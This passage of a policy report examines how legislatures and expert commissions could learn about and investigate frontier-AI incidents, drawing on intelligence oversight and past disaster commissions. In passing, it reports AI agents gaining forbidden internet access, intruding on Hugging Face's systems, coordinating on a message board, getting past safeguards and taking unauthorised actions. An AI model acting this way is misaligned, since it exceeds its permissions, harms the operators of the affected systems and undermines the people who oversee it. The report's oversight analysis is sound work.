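California's Office of Emergency Services will send the legislature one document a year, an anonymised summary of incidents. The office may also forward individual reports to legislators but is not required to. The first summary may omit the Hugging Face intrusion because state officials judged it to be below the reporting threshold.

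With several years of summaries, a lawmaker could see whether a type of incident was becoming more common and argue for a new law or a larger budget. The summaries would not show which company to question or whether the agency had responded well. The FRONTIER Act's annual report to Congress has the same limits, and an incident that happened just after one report could take a year to appear in the next.

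The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says Congress would receive every emergency order the government issued to restrict a model, and a report every six months on the use of such orders. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, would also report each year on whether independent verification organisations were really independent of the AI industry.

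Moran described his bill as an early-warning mechanism, PYMNTS reported. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would give a developer seven days to report an incident after it knew or reasonably believed that one had occurred, and less time if the danger was imminent or ongoing. The Commerce Department would then have 48 hours to inform ten members of Congress about any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm: the Speaker, the House minority leader, the Senate majority and minority leaders, and the chairs of six committees, three in each chamber.

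Someone on that list could call the company the same day, ask the department for a briefing or schedule a hearing while the danger continued. But the department would only have to tell the ten that a report existed, not give them a copy. The list leaves out the senior minority-party member of each committee, so the only minority-party members informed would be the two minority leaders. The bill sets a 30-day deadline for less urgent matters, but read literally, that deadline applies only to supplementary reports. This may be a drafting error, but as written, Congress might never hear of a first report that the department considered less than urgent.

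Like the FRONTIER Act, Moran's bill would have mattered more in May than in July. It covers attempts to gain unauthorised access to tools and systems, unless the only cause was a test designed to provoke them, so a report on the agents' forbidden internet access could have reached Commerce in early June. The ten members would then have heard about it only if an official judged that a message board and some network traffic posed an ongoing risk of serious harm.

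The agency is therefore a gatekeeper, and it may have its own reasons for saying little. In August 2026, five Democratic senators complained that the administration's handling of frontier models was opaque. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. It negotiated privately with the department for eighteen days before the restrictions ended. The senators asked for an explanation within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Commerce would also receive the reports under both federal bills.

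### Intelligence oversight as a model

Legislatures have had a similar problem with spy agencies, whose work is secret and technical. Several have responded by combining regular and special reports with a right to ask for more.

In the United States, the National Security Act requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones still being planned. Under this standard, agencies cannot save bad news for an annual summary, and the committees should not have to guess what to ask. Agency heads must report significant intelligence failures and provide material that either committee requests for its work. The president must also ensure that the committees promptly learn of any illegal activity and what the government is doing to correct it. The law allows agencies to protect especially sensitive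 sources and methods.

For the most sensitive covert actions, the president may limit notice to eight people: the two party leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Even this small group is more balanced between the parties than Moran's list.

Germany's law on its Parliamentary Control Panel, a group of Bundestag members, comes closer to separating the two kinds of report. The federal government must inform the panel comprehensively about the intelligence services' general activities and about "events of particular importance". Since 2016 the law has given examples of such events: major changes in the security situation, internal events that substantially affect a service's work, and individual incidents that politicians or the press are discussing. The panel can demand a report on anything else within its remit.

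The panel meets at least once a quarter. It can require files, question staff and enter the services' premises, although the government may refuse for certain compelling reasons, such as protecting a source. It can also appoint an outside expert, with the same access, to investigate a particular matter, provided that it first hears the government and two-thirds of its members vote in favor. A permanent representative, also added in 2016, investigates for the panel between meetings.

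In 2014 the panel gave such an assignment to Jerzy Montag, a lawyer and former member of parliament. He investigated how the domestic intelligence service had handled an informant known as Corelli, who had moved in neo-Nazi circles. Montag reported in 2015. The following year it became public that the service had since found a mobile phone belonging to Corelli in one of its own safes. An investigator with a right to see everything can still miss evidence that the organisation itself has not found. Anthropic's first search of its test records similarly missed an incident.

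Another weakness of confidential reporting is that lawmakers may learn about a problem and be unable to do much about it. In March 2013 US Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, asked the Director of National Intelligence in a public hearing whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. The director answered, "No, sir," and added, "not wittingly." Wyden knew from classified briefings that the agency was collecting telephone records en masse, but secrecy rules kept him from contradicting the answer. The public learned of the programme from a leak three months later. Lawmakers who receive confidential reports need some way to publish their conclusions.

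| Law or bill | What reaches legislators | When | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Anonymised summary of incidents | Yearly from January 2027 | California's legislature and governor |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Summary of incidents; emergency orders and reports on their use | Summary yearly from 2028; reports on orders every six months | Congress |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Notice that a developer has filed a report | Within 48 hours if the risk is imminent or ongoing | Four party leaders and six committee chairs |
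| US National Security Act | Intelligence activities, failures and illegal conduct | "Currently", with no fixed interval | Two intelligence committees |
| German control panel law | General activities and events of particular importance | Panel meets at least quarterly | Members of the panel |

The comparison with AI fails because spy agencies are part of the government. Legislators approve their budgets and can rewrite their powers, so an agency that misleads a committee may lose funding or powers the next year. AI developers raise their own money, their directors answer to shareholders, and they can assert legal rights against the state that a government agency does not have. The reasons for secrecy differ too. Much of what a developer wants to keep confidential would help its competitors rather than a foreign enemy, and much of an incident report could safely be published.

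The American duty could still apply to the regulator, which is a public body. Congress could require the Under Secretary to keep named committees fully and currently informed about the reports developers file and what the department does about them. That would remove the year's wait in the FRONTIER Act and the guesswork over urgency in Moran's bill, but committees would still know only what the companies told the department.

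### Whether reports arrive and who reads them

Agencies do not always send Congress the reports that a law requires. Since 1986 the president has had to deliver a national security strategy every year, but presidents delivered only seven between 2001 and 2025. Congress has seldom done much about the missing ones, even though the strategy is one of the most prominent reports the government produces.

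Congress receives so many reports that it is hard to keep track of them. In 2014 the Washington Post counted 4,291 reports that Congress expected that year and found that many would go unread. A law passed in December 2022 requires agencies to submit most such reports for publication on a single government website, so outsiders can more easily notice when one is missing. The website would help them track an annual AI summary, but not confidential incident reports.

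Lawmakers may not read even an urgent report that they requested. Before Congress voted in October 2002 to authorise war in Iraq, senators requested a formal intelligence assessment of Iraq's weapons, which ran to 92 pages. The Washington Post later reported, citing the aides who guarded the classified copies, that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past the five-page summary. The doubts of some government experts were mostly in the longer text.

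Reports can also stop at a committee. In 2011 the Justice Department gave the intelligence committees a classified paper on the collection of telephone records so that all members of Congress could read it before voting to renew the law behind the collection. The House committee held briefings but did not send members the letter offering them access to the paper.

Even an unread report has some value, because an agency has to collect the data to write it and a committee can consult it after something goes wrong. But Congress could draw more attention to reports by requiring officials to testify about them. The chair of the Federal Reserve, for example, must testify twice a year alongside a written report on monetary policy. A similar rule would require the Under Secretary to appear before a committee on a known date, and members and their staff would have to prepare questions.

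The staff may not have the expertise to do that well. In 1995 the House cut its committee staff by about a third, and Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, whose roughly 140 employees had written technical studies for congressional committees since the 1970s. GAO set up a science and technology team in 2019 that does some of the same work. According to MeriTalk, Senator Ben Ray Luján wrote in September 2026 that AI was advancing faster than Congress's committee structures and technical capacity could consistently evaluate.

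Associated Press' *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes an April 2026 roundtable at which a House subcommittee met AI executives and academics. Members asked about federal workers' use of chatbots, fake pornographic images, the war with Iran, energy use and whether humanity was engineering its own destruction. These were fair questions, but a single session could hardly cover any of them in depth. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put sensible safeguards in place.

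Other parliaments are also trying to build their own knowledge. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary oversight of AI* (2026) reports that South Africa's parliament is training its members in the basics of AI, while an Irish parliamentary committee relies heavily on a council of academics.

### Letters, briefings, hearings and subpoenas

When a report is missing or leaves questions unanswered, legislators can ask for more information. In the summer of 2026, the legislators most eager to question AI companies were in the minority party and had little power to compel answers.

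On 31 July some 40 civil society organisations signed Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), an open letter asking Congress for a formal inquiry. On 3 August the House Homeland Security Committee requested a briefing from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A week later Representative Greg Casar and 18 other members urged Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule public hearings where the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath, according to *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026), from Casar's office.

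Casar and his colleagues could only ask for a hearing. The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* explains that the minority party cannot convene one or issue a subpoena, and that scheduling was up to Johnson and the Republican committee chairs. Johnson had met Altman in June and afterwards spoke of a "light touch" approach. By mid-August there had been no hearing or subpoena.

Casar also wrote directly to OpenAI, in a letter signed by 29 members, and to Anthropic, in a letter signed by 22. The OpenAI letter contained 23 questions and set a deadline of 24 August. Some were about facts that no American law clearly required the company to report, such as how many times in the past year a model in internal use had taken unauthorised action outside its limits. Another was about what OpenAI still did not know about the incident. OpenAI published its much fuller account two days after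 the deadline, though it is unclear whether the letter influenced this. Anthropic's first reply was incomplete, so Casar's office sent a follow-up letter.

California's attorney general asked OpenAI about a similar subject in a request backed by the state's investigative powers, and the state says it learned of more than 80 losses of control. The two requests were not identical, so the comparison is imperfect. But a company that receives a letter from members of the minority party can choose which questions to answer, and it faces little consequence for skipping the awkward ones.

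The legal risk of lying to Congress also depends on who is asking. The federal law on false statements covers congressional investigations and reviews conducted under a committee's authority, but probably not an answer to a letter that members sent on their own initiative.

| Tool | Who can use it | Must the company cooperate? | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from individual members | Any member | No | Casar's letters to OpenAI and Anthropic |
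| Committee letter or briefing request | Usually the committee's chair | No, though a subpoena may follow | House Homeland Security Committee's request to Altman |
| Hearing | The chair or a committee majority | Not without a subpoena | Senate Banking Committee's questioning of Nvidia's chief executive |
| Subpoena | A committee majority, or a chair with delegated power | Yes, subject to legal objections | None to OpenAI or Anthropic by mid-August |

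A private briefing can go into technical and commercially sensitive detail, and staff can ask follow-up questions for hours. In a hearing, each member usually has about five minutes, so a witness can often wait out a difficult line of questioning. But a briefing may leave no public record. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) object to the nine closed forums on AI that Senator Chuck Schumer organised in 2023, because technology executives had extraordinary access to senators and neither the press nor the public could check what they said. Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy also contributed to the failure of several AI bills, because few people outside understood the need for them. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations.

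Committees can question the same person in private and in public. In early December 2026 lawmakers questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, once each way about a matter involving advanced chips and China. AP reported that he did little to ease their concerns. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained that its Republican chairman had kept the committee out of the private interview, even though its regular intelligence briefings made it especially well placed to ask about export controls.

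For AI incidents, a subpoena's main advantage may be that it can reach documents and third parties. Casar's group had to ask Anthropic why its contractor Irregular had not detected the problem. A committee could subpoena Irregular's own records and the messages OpenAI staff exchanged in May. Enforcing a subpoena can be slow if a company refuses to comply, but most companies instead negotiate over what they will hand over.

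A letter from someone who can issue a subpoena carries more weight. In September Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, told Altman that the subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control on 3 January 2027. Lau and colleagues report that they hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. President Trump can veto their bills but not their hearings or subpoenas. Casar will still need a committee chair to act on his requests. Moran's bill and the FRONTIER Act will lapse unless the old Congress passes them before it ends, so committee investigations may be the main way Congress learns about AI incidents in early 2027.

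A minority of committee members can also demand information, but only from the government. A 1928 federal law directs executive agencies to provide information when any seven members of the House's main oversight committee, or any five members of its Senate counterpart, request it on a matter within their committee's jurisdiction. The courts have not settled whether members can enforce these requests. The law does not apply to private companies, but it could apply to reports that companies have filed with the Commerce Department. A reporting duty would therefore give future minorities a somewhat stronger claim to information than Casar had in August, unless the new law restricted who could see the reports.

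### The dispute over an AI committee

Responsibility for AI is spread across Congress. When Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, the House referred it to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Moran's list of people to notify includes the chairs of those two committees, the intelligence committees, and two other Senate committees. No single committee would be responsible for following every report.

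Several lawmakers want a single committee on AI. It could be a select committee, which one chamber creates for a particular purpose, or a joint committee with members from both. The idea predates the 2026 incidents. In 2024 the House set up a bipartisan, 24-member task force to study AI and make recommendations but not write legislation, according to GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force* (2024). After it finished, Obernolte, one of its leaders, pushed for a select committee. He told Axios (2025) that existing committees were resisting because they feared losing jurisdiction, though he said the aim was not to take it from them. Johnson then refused to reconvene the task force, according to MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts*, and House Democrats created their own commission in December 2025.

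Lawmakers made more of these proposals after the summer. Keith (2026) reports in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* that Senator Ruben Gallego asked for a select committee on 9 September and Luján on 24 September. Luján argued that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" and that task forces and caucuses cannot replace a body able to build expertise and conduct sustained oversight. The select committee would hold hearings and coordinate the work of other committees without replacing them. Luján did not specify in his letter who would sit on it or exactly what it would cover.

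In November Senator John Hickenlooper asked the two candidates for Democratic leader in the Senate, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, about creating an AI committee. Hickenlooper favoured a select committee, while Van Hollen wanted a joint one that would leave legislation to the existing committees, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026). Van Hollen lost to Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer has not stated his position. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee. Lau and colleagues, citing Semafor, report that some incoming House chairs have been lobbying against one.

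Those chairs have an obvious interest in keeping their powers, but there are also better arguments for their position. Existing committees can write bills, whereas a select committee often can only recommend them. Congress's earlier working groups and task forces on AI also produced mostly road maps and recommendations. Existing committees have staff who know the agencies involved, and some already have plans. Zoe Lofgren, who is expected to lead the House science committee, named AI among her legislative priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics first.

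Ireland's parliament set up a joint committee on AI in November 2024 that examines the technology's use in every government department. The committee's deputy chair, who is not a neutral judge, told the Inter-Parliamentary Union that a permanent version might be the best long-term arrangement. The committee mainly studies how government adopts AI rather than what happens inside frontier developers, but it shows that a parliament can run a dedicated AI committee alongside departmental ones.

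Congress went much further in 1946, when it gave a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy sole control over bills on nuclear matters. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", a phrase that intelligence law later adopted. The committee's members and staff became experts, but many critics thought they also became champions of the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished the committee in 1977. *Parliamentary Oversight of Intelligence Agencies* (Bochel and Defty, 2017) identifies the same danger in intelligence oversight, where privileged access can win overseers over to the agencies they are supposed to question.

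They also found that a specialist committee can make it harder for other committees to obtain information. After Britain created its Intelligence and Security Committee, the government refused several other parliamentary committees access to intelligence material, saying only the specialist body was entitled to it. An American AI committee could have the same effect if it alone received incident reports. A chair investigating an AI failure at a bank or hospital might have to ask a rival committee for the evidence.

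The existing chairs' objections mostly concern who writes the laws, so they apply less to a committee that only receives reports, investigates incidents and shares what it learns. Congress could give that job to a new select committee or to an existing committee in each chamber. Either would need technical staff, subpoena power, and a rule that other committees may see the reports when their work requires it. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Moran and two Democrats launched in November, has none of these. It plans to respond quickly when AI systems fail, but will rely on its members' contacts in industry and government to find out what happened.

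## Temporary expert commissions appointed after a failure

A legislature that lacks technical staff can appoint outsiders to investigate for it. A temporary commission investigates a single failure and dissolves after it reports. Someone in authority first decides that the failure deserves an investigation and chooses the members. The members then need a mandate that sets the questions they must answer, and some way to obtain evidence. They usually hold hearings before publishing a report, and the government decides which of their recommendations to follow.

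Any of these steps can go wrong, as five well-documented commissions show. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board studied the 2003 breakup of a space shuttle returning to Earth, which killed seven astronauts. The 9/11 Commission examined the terrorist attacks of 2001, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission examined the banking collapse of 2008. A presidential commission investigated the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for the oil company BP in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed 11 workers and caused an enormous spill. Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed a commission to investigate the 2011 meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

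| Commission | Who appointed it | Members | Power to compel evidence | Working period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia board | The head of NASA, the agency under investigation | 13 | No subpoenas, but access to NASA's staff and files | February to August 2003 (almost 7 months) |
| 9/11 Commission | President and congressional leaders, under a statute | 10 | Subpoenas | November 2002 to July 2004 (20 months) |
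| Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission | Congressional leaders, under a statute | 10 | Subpoenas | July 2009 to January 2011 (18 months) |
| Deepwater Horizon commission | President | 7 | None | May 2010 to January 2011 (under 8 months) |
| Fukushima commission | The Diet, under a statute | 10 | Could ask the Diet to compel evidence | December 2011 to July 2012 (7 months) |

### Starting the investigation

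After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA wrote procedures for investigating the next disaster. Under the charter reproduced in SpaceRef's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) Charter* (2003), NASA's administrator could activate a board of at least seven members after a serious shuttle accident. According to another account published by SpaceRef, the Columbia board was in place within two hours after NASA lost the shuttle's signal.

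Elsewhere, politicians had to create a commission from scratch. The Bush administration at first opposed an independent inquiry into the September 11 attacks, and victims' families lobbied hard for one. The law creating the commission came more than 14 months after the attacks. In Japan, the Diet's commission began work almost nine months after the Fukushima meltdowns. By then the government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations had been working for half a year.

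President Obama appointed the Deepwater Horizon commission by executive order about a month after the explosion. An executive order is quick, but it cannot grant subpoena power, and the commission also needed Congress to approve extra money. SEJournal, a magazine for environmental reporters, reported that Congress stripped $12 million for the commission from a spending bill before leaving for its August recess.

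Who appoints the members also affects how they divide. Republicans and Democrats each had five seats on the 9/11 Commission. On the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Democratic leaders chose six members and Republican leaders four, so the Democratic appointees could outvote the Republican ones.

### Choosing the members

The Columbia board consisted mostly of people who investigated accidents or managed dangerous technology for a living. Harold Gehman, a retired admiral, chaired it. Troxell's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Synopsis* lists among the members the heads of the Navy's and Air Force's safety centres, the FAA's director of accident investigation, a Stanford physicist and the former astronaut Sally Ride. One member ran a NASA research centre.

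The 9/11 Commission's members were mainly former politicians and lawyers, who relied on a specialist staff. Its first chairman, Henry Kissinger, resigned within weeks rather than disclose his consulting firm's clients. His replacement, Thomas Kean, was a former governor of New Jersey.

The Deepwater Horizon commission included a former senator, an environmental campaigner and a marine scientist, but nobody from the drilling industry. In the House debate recorded in the Congressional Record as *Granting Subpoena Power to Commission Investigating BP Deepwater Oil Spill* (2010), critics objected that the commissioners lacked drilling expertise and that some already opposed offshore drilling. The commission hired petroleum engineers as advisers, which addressed the first objection but not the second.

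For its commission on the Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan found members who understood nuclear power but did not depend on the companies that ran it. One member, Mitsuhiko Tanaka, had helped design a reactor vessel for Fukushima Daiichi as an engineer at a Hitachi company and had later become a public critic of the industry. Tanaka explains in *Report on the National Diet of Japan Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation* that the commission was the first investigative panel of private-sector experts set up by the Diet, Japan's parliament.

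### The mandate and who writes it

NASA had written in advance the terms of an investigation into itself. Members of Congress questioned whether such a board could be independent, and Gehman asked for changes. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the charter went through three drafts before NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, signed a new one on 18 February 2003. The new charter freed the board from NASA's standard investigation procedures and let members publish minority reports. O'Keefe also authorised the board to pursue "whatever avenue you deem appropriate".

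The Columbia Accident Investigation Board used that freedom to look beyond the immediate cause of the accident. A piece of insulating foam had struck the shuttle's left wing during launch and made a hole that let in hot gas during re-entry. The board concluded that NASA's management practices were as much a cause as the foam. Under a mandate limited to the physical cause, it might have recommended only better foam.

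The only outside investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion so far began in much the same way, but its terms were not revised. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, and set the terms of their review. Fortune reported that they had a few days at the company's offices and could examine roughly the week of the breach. Their scope excluded the warning signs from May and a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after that week. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told the magazine that these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible.

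A mandate can also be too broad. Congress gave the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission 22 areas to examine, from the housing market to executive pay. A Senate subcommittee investigated the same crisis through a few case studies, including one failed bank and one investment bank. Its staff reviewed 50 million pages, conducted 150 interviews and produced a 750-page report that members of both parties endorsed, according to Bean (2021), who worked on it. The narrower focus did not make the subcommittee faster, since it took over two years, but it may have helped the two parties agree because they were judging particular transactions instead of the whole American economy.

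### Getting facts out of private companies

Two of the five commissions dealt mainly with government bodies. The other three investigated companies that faced lawsuits and possible prosecution, as a frontier developer would after a serious incident.

Subpoena power is useful even when a commission seldom needs it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission could compel testimony and documents, but the vast majority of companies and individuals cooperated without an order, according to its *Work of the Commission*. They knew that an order could follow. The 9/11 Commission issued only three subpoenas, to the FAA, the Defense Department and New York City. It obtained everything it asked for, but "always after a lot of resistance and criticism", commission member Slade Gorton said, as quoted by KQ2. It subpoenaed the FAA after staff learned in interviews that the agency had not handed over tapes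 and other records it should have produced. The commissioners then said they would reconsider their policy of relying on requests.

A company can comply with a commission's demand for records and still hinder its investigation. In June 2010 the financial crisis commission subpoenaed the investment bank Goldman Sachs, complaining that the bank had sent roughly 2.5 billion pages without answering specific questions. The ten commissioners and their small staff could not read that much. Software can now search such records much faster, and Hugging Face and Anthropic both used AI agents to examine records of the 2026 incidents. A commission on AI would still need to know which records existed before it could tell whether any were missing.

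The Deepwater Horizon commission had no subpoena power. Congress had given that power to earlier presidential commissions, including the one on the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. The House voted twice to give it to the Deepwater Horizon commission, but the Senate refused, which frustrated co-chair Bob Graham, according to Healthy Gulf's *Commission Frustrated With Congressional Inaction*. Public Citizen's *The Power of Subpoena* describes how the commission's chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, repeatedly pointed out gaps in the evidence that subpoena power could have helped to fill.

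Even so, the commission learned a good deal. BP owned the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement meant to seal the well. Each had reason to produce evidence against the other two, and the commission also used testimony compelled by a parallel government inquiry. Halliburton gave the commission the ingredients of its cement, and the commission had the oil company Chevron test them. All nine tests indicated that the mixture was unstable. Halliburton's own documents showed that tests done before the explosion had also indicated the problem.

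Investigators who rely on voluntary cooperation may learn too late that evidence was destroyed or that they were misinformed. In 2013 Halliburton pleaded guilty to destroying computer simulations that its staff had run after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, before the commission began its hearings. At Fukushima, Tanaka and his colleagues on the commission wanted to inspect cooling equipment in one of the reactor buildings to see whether the earthquake had damaged it before the tsunami arrived. They cancelled the visit after a TEPCO official told them that the building was completely dark. Daylight actually came through the building's new cover, and there was lighting inside. After the newspaper Asahi Shimbun reported this in 2013, a panel hired by TEPCO concluded that the official had made an honest mistake, but the commission had already published its report without seeing the equipment.

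Independent experiments helped where testimony could not settle a question. NASA managers had doubted that light foam could seriously damage a wing, but in July 2003 the Columbia board's investigators fired a piece of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches across. After an AI failure, investigators could similarly rerun the model under altered conditions, as Anthropic did when it found that its first explanation was wrong. A commission would need access to the model, even if the company had never released it, and enough computing power to run it many times.

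The Deepwater Horizon commission's experience suggests that an AI commission without subpoena power would do best when several companies hold parts of the evidence. Hugging Face has records of what OpenAI's agents did to its systems, and Irregular has records of the faulty tests it built for Anthropic. Nobody outside OpenAI has records of who knew about the agents' message board in May, so a commission would most need subpoena power to investigate that question.

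A commission's subpoena power also may not extend to a company in another country. In February 2026 an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account the previous June over worrisome conversations but had not told the police. The province's chief coroner ordered an inquest, a public hearing into the deaths. He said he could not compel an American company to take part, but he expected most businesses to cooperate because it was in their interest (The Canadian Press, 2026). By September the province was suing OpenAI in California. The province's attorney general said the company had refused to let officials see the conversations, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*.

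### Hearings in public and interviews in private

Public hearings put pressure on witnesses and let outsiders judge the evidence, but people speak more cautiously when their employer and its lawyers are watching. The Columbia board held public hearings for experts and officials while promising confidentiality to many of the NASA employees it interviewed. Some members of Congress objected to this secrecy and negotiated limited access to the transcripts. NASA also put the board's civilian members on its payroll, which helped the board meet in private but made it look less independent.

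Japan's commission broadcast its sessions online, some with English interpretation, and questioned the former prime minister and TEPCO's leaders in public. The Japanese public had reason to distrust official accounts of the accident, and the broadcasts let people compare the evidence with the commission's report. The commission's staff also surveyed thousands of evacuees and plant workers, who could describe events that no official had recorded.

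An AI commission could take some testimony in private and some in public, as the Columbia board did. Junior engineers could explain confidentially what they had noticed and whom they had told, while executives would publicly answer for the company's decisions. Evidence about how a model got past a safeguard would have to stay private no matter who gave it.

### Agreement, dissent and what followed

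A commission's report is more useful to legislators when its members agree. All ten members of the 9/11 Commission signed its report, although they had argued over the conduct of two presidents in an election year. Members of the financial crisis commission split along party lines and produced three competing reports. The six Democrats blamed failures of regulation, corporate governance and risk management, and concluded that the crisis had been avoidable. Three Republicans wrote a 26-page dissent that put more weight on global causes, and a fourth blamed government housing policy. A review carried by KUNC (2011) found that the reports differed more in style than in substance, but each party could still cite the one it preferred.

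| Commission | Evidence | Main finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia board | Over 30,000 documents and 200 formal interviews | Foam broke the wing; management was as much to blame | NASA met 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight |
| 9/11 Commission | Over 2.5 million pages and 1,200 interviews | Agencies did not share information or grasp the threat | A 2004 law reorganised the intelligence agencies; Congress left most of its own committee structure alone |
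| Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission | Millions of pages and over 700 witnesses | The majority found the crisis avoidable | The main reform law had passed six months earlier |
| Deepwater Horizon commission | Voluntary documents and interviews; nine cement tests | Avoidable errors by three companies, and weak safety practices across the industry | A 2012 law sent most of the resulting fines to Gulf restoration; Congress did not raise the cap on oil companies' liability |
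| Fukushima commission | 900 hours of testimony from 1,167 people | A "manmade" disaster, caused by collusion among government, regulators and TEPCO | The lower house created a committee on nuclear issues; a law for a new regulator had passed two weeks earlier |

These evidence figures come from the commissions' own accounts, including SpaceRef's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Executive Summary* (2003) and the preface to the 9/11 Commission's report. The Fukushima figures come from Beyond Nuclear's *Japanese Diet Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission official report published*. The figures measure effort better than quality, since the 900 hours counted for Japan include TEPCO's false statement about the dark building.

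Even changes an agency makes in good faith may not last. *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts* reprints the investigators' finding that NASA had reorganised its management after Challenger, but its old culture remained intact. When the shuttle flew again in July 2005, another large piece of foam broke off. It missed the wing, but NASA suspended flights for another year.

A commission that has dissolved cannot check whether anyone followed its advice. To keep checking, the 9/11 commissioners raised private money and continued as a nonprofit group, which published a report card in December 2005 giving the government five failing grades. Members of the Deepwater Horizon commission later did something similar and gave Congress a D. Japanese law requires the government to report to the Diet every year on its response to the Fukushima commission. That commission also recommended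 further independent investigation committees, according to Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012), but the Diet has not made regular use of them.

The financial crisis commission had to refer possible crimes to prosecutors. In 2016 Senator Elizabeth Warren examined newly released records of these referrals. She counted nine individuals who had been referred and found that prosecutors had not charged any of them.

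### Whether commissions cause reform

In *An Empirical Analysis of Failed Intelligence Reforms Before September 11* (2006), the political scientist Amy Zegart tracked 340 intelligence recommendations from 12 commissions and other expert groups between 1991 and 2001. The US government fully carried out 35 of them and took no action on 268. Another political scientist, Jordan Tama, studied US national security commissions over a longer period in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011) and was more optimistic. He found that commissions can bring about reform, especially after a crisis, because politicians want to act and a bipartisan report gives them something safe to adopt.

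Tama's result doesn't rule out that a crisis would have produced the same reforms without a commission. The creation of a Director of National Intelligence, who oversees all the American spy agencies, helps to separate the two effects. Experts had proposed such a post for decades. A joint inquiry by the congressional intelligence committees recommended it again in December 2002, little more than a year after the attacks, but Congress did not create it. The 9/11 Commission recommended it in July 2004, and Congress passed it into law that December. Victims' families campaigned for the commission's proposals and an election was approaching, so the report was not the only pressure on Congress. But the attacks and the joint inquiry's report had not been enough to produce the reform.

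Alastair Stark's *Public Inquiries, Policy Learning, and the Threat of Future Crises* (2018) also reached a fairly favourable verdict, using interviews and documents from inquiries in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. Researchers could not choose which disasters got a commission, so these studies show when reform tends to follow a commission, not how much of it the commission caused. They suggest that a commission on AI would have more influence if it were appointed after an incident that frightened the public than if it were appointed in a quiet year to study the future.

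### Calls for a commission on AI

Nobody appears to have published a developed plan for a temporary commission on a particular AI failure. In the nearest proposal, *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026), Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, calls on Congress to create a bipartisan commission that would make its first report within six months. Its members would include the leaders of relevant congressional committees, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of the public interest and of business, including AI developers. The commission would consider what the federal government's role should be, what responsibilities developers and users of their systems have, how information should flow between companies and governments, and which international agreements are most urgent.

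Baird's proposed commission would work on policy rather than investigate. Baird does not ask it to establish what happened at OpenAI or Anthropic, and does not mention subpoenas. Seats for developers would make sense in a group that drafts rules, but a commission could hardly include the companies it was investigating.

Baird offers two precedents, the 9/11 Commission and a congressional commission of the 1990s that proposed redirecting the intelligence agencies towards new threats such as terrorism. The 1990s commission is among the 12 groups in Zegart's study, whose recommendations the government mostly ignored until after the 9/11 attacks. Baird's account of a private task force is more encouraging. The Markle Foundation, which she then led, convened it in 2002 to work on how agencies share information. She writes that agencies began to adopt the task force's ideas before the 9/11 Commission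 had reported.

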